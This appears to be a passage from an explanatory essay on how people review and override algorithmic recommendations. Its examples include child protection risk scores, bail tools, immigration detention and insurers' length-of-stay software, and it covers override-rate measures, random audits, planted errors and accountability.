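| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. If so, overrides will become less useful on more tasks as software improves. The pattern holds for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

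These averages describe only the tasks that researchers chose. Someone judging a hotel review, for example, has only the text, which the AI also has. But a nurse who has watched a patient try to stand knows something that the software may not.

### Call workers who noticed a fault

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will need to leave home reaches 18, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory. During the period studied, a worker could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval, so overriding the tool was harder than following it.

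After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had been giving the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked how workers had responded to the wrong ones. Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases marked as mandatory but only 57 percent of those marked by mistake.

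Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The results suggest that they chose well, since more than half of the underscored cases they sent for investigation led the county to offer services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

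The workers took some account of the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the cases it would have rated as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent of the cases it rated that way.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several likely reasons for this success. Workers had heard or read the original allegation and could look up the family's correct history in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It may also have helped that the tool showed a number without an explanation. Workers might have relied on a plausible summary instead of opening the records.

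The study compares faulty scores with the scores the tool should have produced. Many of the faulty scores were only slightly off, and a child with a correct score of 17 may have needed help as much as one with an 18. The results therefore show that workers can notice bad inputs, but are weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool that is working properly.

A randomised trial in another county addresses that question more directly. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of child protection workers a similar score for some families but not others, and the teams were free to ignore it. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The teams' discussion notes suggest that seeing the score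 reminded them to consider things it left out, such as recent changes in the family.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the score would have done alone. They couldn't test this directly because a group with no human decision was legally and practically impossible. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report another randomised evaluation, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster care to the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Neither trial varied the penalty for overriding, so the two trials show that people can decide well when they are free to override a score, but not how much a penalty would have harmed their decisions.

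The evidence from immigration detention is less encouraging. In June 2017, a tool used by immigration officers stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that detention recommendations then became much more common, but officers were only slightly more likely to override them, and supervisors overruled more of the officers' decisions to release people. Requiring a supervisor's approval may add only a short conversation in one office but nearly prohibit overrides in another.

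### Information, skill and feedback

Overrides are most likely to help when the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks. The bail judges had little chance to learn any. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the more successful judges gave greater weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used. The less successful judges gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race.

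Extra information can also mislead. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less successful judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk people. The rates of missed court dates and new arrests among these judges' defendants did not detectably improve.

Skill matters too, but seniority doesn't predict it well. The more and less successful judges had a similar number of years of experience. The clearest difference in their backgrounds was that the more successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

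Reviewers also need to find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy (2025)* reanalyses earlier experiments and finds tentative signs that people combine their judgement with an AI's more successfully when they learn the outcomes. Explanations were associated with better results when people also received feedback, and with worse results when they did not. Reviewers who never learn the outcomes cannot tell which persuasive explanations were wrong.

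By these standards, a nursing home case manager who has spoken with the patient and the staff should be better placed to override software than a bail judge reading a report, although the case manager often doesn't learn what happened after a discharge. naviHealth's length-of-stay targets therefore discouraged some of the disagreement that was most likely to be informative.

### Why an override rate is not enough

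The rate at which staff reject recommendations does not show which ones they reject, though an insurer might cite a rate of one in ten to defend its review. In this invented example, four offices each handle 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| Office | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 of 100 (55%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 10% | 90 |
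| B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 10% | 180 |
| C | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 24% | 220 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but B's reviewers do no better than if they picked cases at random. A better measure is the gap between the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override and the share of right ones. The gap is 50 percentage points in office A and zero in B. It is also zero for reviewers who never override and for those who always do, so reviewers can't improve it just by overriding more or less often.

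The gap measures whether reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones, but not whether they reduce the number of errors. Office C has a gap of 40 points but ends up with more errors than office D, because right recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones. An employer needs to know both override rates, how often the software is wrong, and how much harm each kind of error does.

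The gap between override rates for wrong and right recommendations was 54 percentage points among physicians in Festor and colleagues' intensive care simulation and 34 among nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study. In Allegheny County, call workers overrode 43 percent of the mistaken mandatory labels and 34 percent of all mandatory labels. The second figure includes the mistaken labels, so the gap must be at least 9 points. It would be 12 if a quarter of the labels were mistaken. Call workers are not necessarily worse than physicians at spotting errors, because the unsafe drug doses in the simulation were extreme, while most of the faulty scores in Allegheny County were only slightly off.

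To measure how much more often reviewers override wrong recommendations than right ones, someone has to establish which recommendations were wrong, including those that reviewers accepted. This takes an audit of randomly chosen accepted cases, because appeals cover only the denials that patients choose to contest. Suppose reviewers override 100 of 1,000 recommendations, and an independent clinician reads all 100 overrides and a random 90 of the 900 accepted cases. The clinician finds that half the overrides corrected an error and that five of the 90 accepted recommendations were wrong, which implies about 50 wrong recommendations among all 900. The reviewers therefore overrode about half of the wrong recommendations and 6 percent of the right ones.

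Five errors in a sample of 90 are too few to estimate precisely what share of the wrong recommendations the reviewers caught. The true error rate among accepted cases could plausibly be between 2 and 12 percent, so the reviewers may have caught between 30 and 75 percent of the wrong recommendations. An audit of this size could detect a very weak review, but it is too small to rank individual reviewers fairly.

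The auditor should not know what the reviewer decided, because the auditor might defer to that decision. The federal inspector general's expert review of denied requests shows that such audits are feasible in health insurance. That review was retrospective, and routine audits of reviewers' judgement are still largely a proposal.

### Planting errors

Audits find few mistakes when mistakes are rare, but an employer can deliberately create some. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed tasks in a simple flight simulator. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always right. The experimenter arranged for the aid to give six wrong instructions and miss six other events.

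Students with the aid followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. They also overlooked 2.4 of the six events that the aid missed, while students without it overlooked 0.2 of the same events. Still, students with the aid handled 89 of 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for the others. A supervisor looking only at total performance would have seen the improvement but not that students had largely stopped checking.

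In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors in the work of current AI systems. If a reviewer misses one, the employer could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. Yin and colleagues use a model to show that planted errors can also give reviewers a reason to keep checking when real errors are rare.

An insurer would need to make the false cases indistinguishable from real ones and intercept them before they affected a patient. It should also score how reviewers treat correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer could score well by rejecting everything. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. The method has worked as a measuring tool in simulations, but there is little sign that insurers use it on their own reviewers.

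### Making reviewers think before they agree

If anchoring is the problem, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the software's prediction. A case manager, for example, would read the notes and enter an expected discharge date, and the screen would then show the predicted one. The employer could also see how often the prediction changed the case manager's mind and whether the change was an improvement.

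The evidence for having reviewers answer before they see the AI's advice comes mainly from experiments. The intensive care physicians and the dermatologists both answered first, but neither experiment compared this order with the reverse, so the order may not explain either result. Answering first also uses up much of the time that the software is supposed to save. An office could limit this method to a random share of cases or to those where a mistake would do the most harm.

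A less demanding approach is to interrupt reviewers with a question. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking what evidence would change the person's mind or what assumption an approval rests on. Before accepting a proposed end date, a physician might have to identify the note showing that the patient can get out of bed safely. These prompts are for people about to accept advice, and they have been tested much less in workplaces than the written justification for antibiotics, which applied only to doctors who rejected advice. Like drug alerts, they would probably lose their effect if they appeared in every case.

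Designers can also leave out the recommendation and show only the information behind it. Albright found that a recommendation changed Kentucky judges' decisions beyond the effect of the risk level. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the tool showed a score and the team made the choice. A nursing home tool could show a range for how long comparable patients stayed, without proposing a date. That might make insurers' reviewers less inclined to settle on a single day, but nobody appears to have tested it on them.

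### Accountability for what?

Holding reviewers accountable for their decisions has helped in some laboratory experiments. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Skitka and colleagues in which social accountability reduced automation bias. In a smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a combat simulation. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

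Accountability has had less clear effects on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may improve checking, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. The experimenter's instruction may also have added nothing because experienced pilots already take responsibility seriously.

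Accountability can make people more likely to follow an algorithm if the public notices only one kind of mistake. Voters hear about released defendants who commit crimes, but rarely about detained defendants who would not have. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain people just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed.

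An insurer that wants accurate decisions would therefore have to hold reviewers accountable for both wrongful denials and needless approvals, whether or not the reviewers agreed with the software. A random audit makes this possible because it finds both kinds of error. Nobody has yet tested this form of accountability on insurers' staff.

### Lowering the cost of disagreement

The most direct remedy is to remove the penalties and extra work that discourage overrides. An insurer could judge case managers by audits of their decisions instead of comparing their lists with the predicted length of stay. Mitchell and colleagues propose removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and keeping review separate from anyone who benefits when the software's output is accepted. No trial has directly tested these proposals. The closest evidence is that antibiotic prescribing rebounded after doctors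 no longer had to justify it, and most of those extra overrides were bad.

An employer could fairly easily test the effect of its length-of-stay target by dropping it for a random half of its teams, leaving the software unchanged, and having outside clinicians audit both groups. If the target had been preventing only unjustified extensions, the teams without it would override more correct recommendations but no more incorrect ones. If it had also been preventing justified extensions, those teams would override more incorrect recommendations too.

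A more modest change is to require equal paperwork for agreeing and overriding. If reviewers must explain only their overrides, 1,000 decisions with 100 overrides produce 100 explanations. An office could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of all decisions. Reviewers would write the same number of explanations, but agreeing would no longer save them work. However, managers would receive explanations for only about ten of the overrides, so they would learn less about where the software fails. This remedy, too, is untested in offices like those that use the Home Office's immigration tool.

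Another option is to let software approve requests but never propose a denial. Its mistakes would then cost the insurer money rather than deprive patients of care, and human reviewers would have more time for doubtful cases. Many insurers say they already work this way, but they have not published comparisons of wrongful denials with and without the restriction.

Research on dividing work between people and AI offers only indirect support. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain was small and could have been due to chance. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues reported better results where people and AI divided the work, but they call this part of their analysis exploratory. Although EviCore's software cannot deny a request, the company could reportedly still increase denials by changing which requests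 went to a reviewer. Barring the software from denying requests would protect patients more if the insurer also had to record every change to the threshold for review.

### When software produces more than people can read

Even a reviewer with no reason to defer may lose interest. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not see whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer wanted to assess the comments first, so the assistant received only one update based on them.

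The researchers then redesigned the screen. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to read, which made the work more interesting, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community. But the tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. Eight people are too few to show whether such changes help reviewers catch errors. The tutors' complaint is still worth taking seriously in insurance, where a case manager may argue for a longer stay and never learn the outcome.

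The volume is also growing. An AI agent can carry out a long series of steps, such as collecting records, summarising them and drafting a letter. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce plans and actions faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that users asked repeatedly for approval stop paying close attention. Relying on the software can also erode the skills needed to check it. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers and older kinds of automation. But the argument about volume is hard to dispute, since Cigna's doctors could not have read their files even when a simple matching program selected them.

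Agents could also make it harder to notice faulty scores the way Allegheny County's workers did, by comparing them with the call and the original records. If an agent writes the summary and proposes the decision, one misread note can make both wrong in the same way. A reviewer who lacks access to the original file, or time to read it, will then see no conflict between them.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting what an agent may do without approval, grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together, and scheduling breaks and changes of task. A simpler limit for an insurer would be to cap the software's proposed denials at the number reviewers have time to read carefully. If each file takes 12 minutes and the reviewers have 100 hours, the software could propose up to 500 denials, and the insurer would pay the remaining claims.
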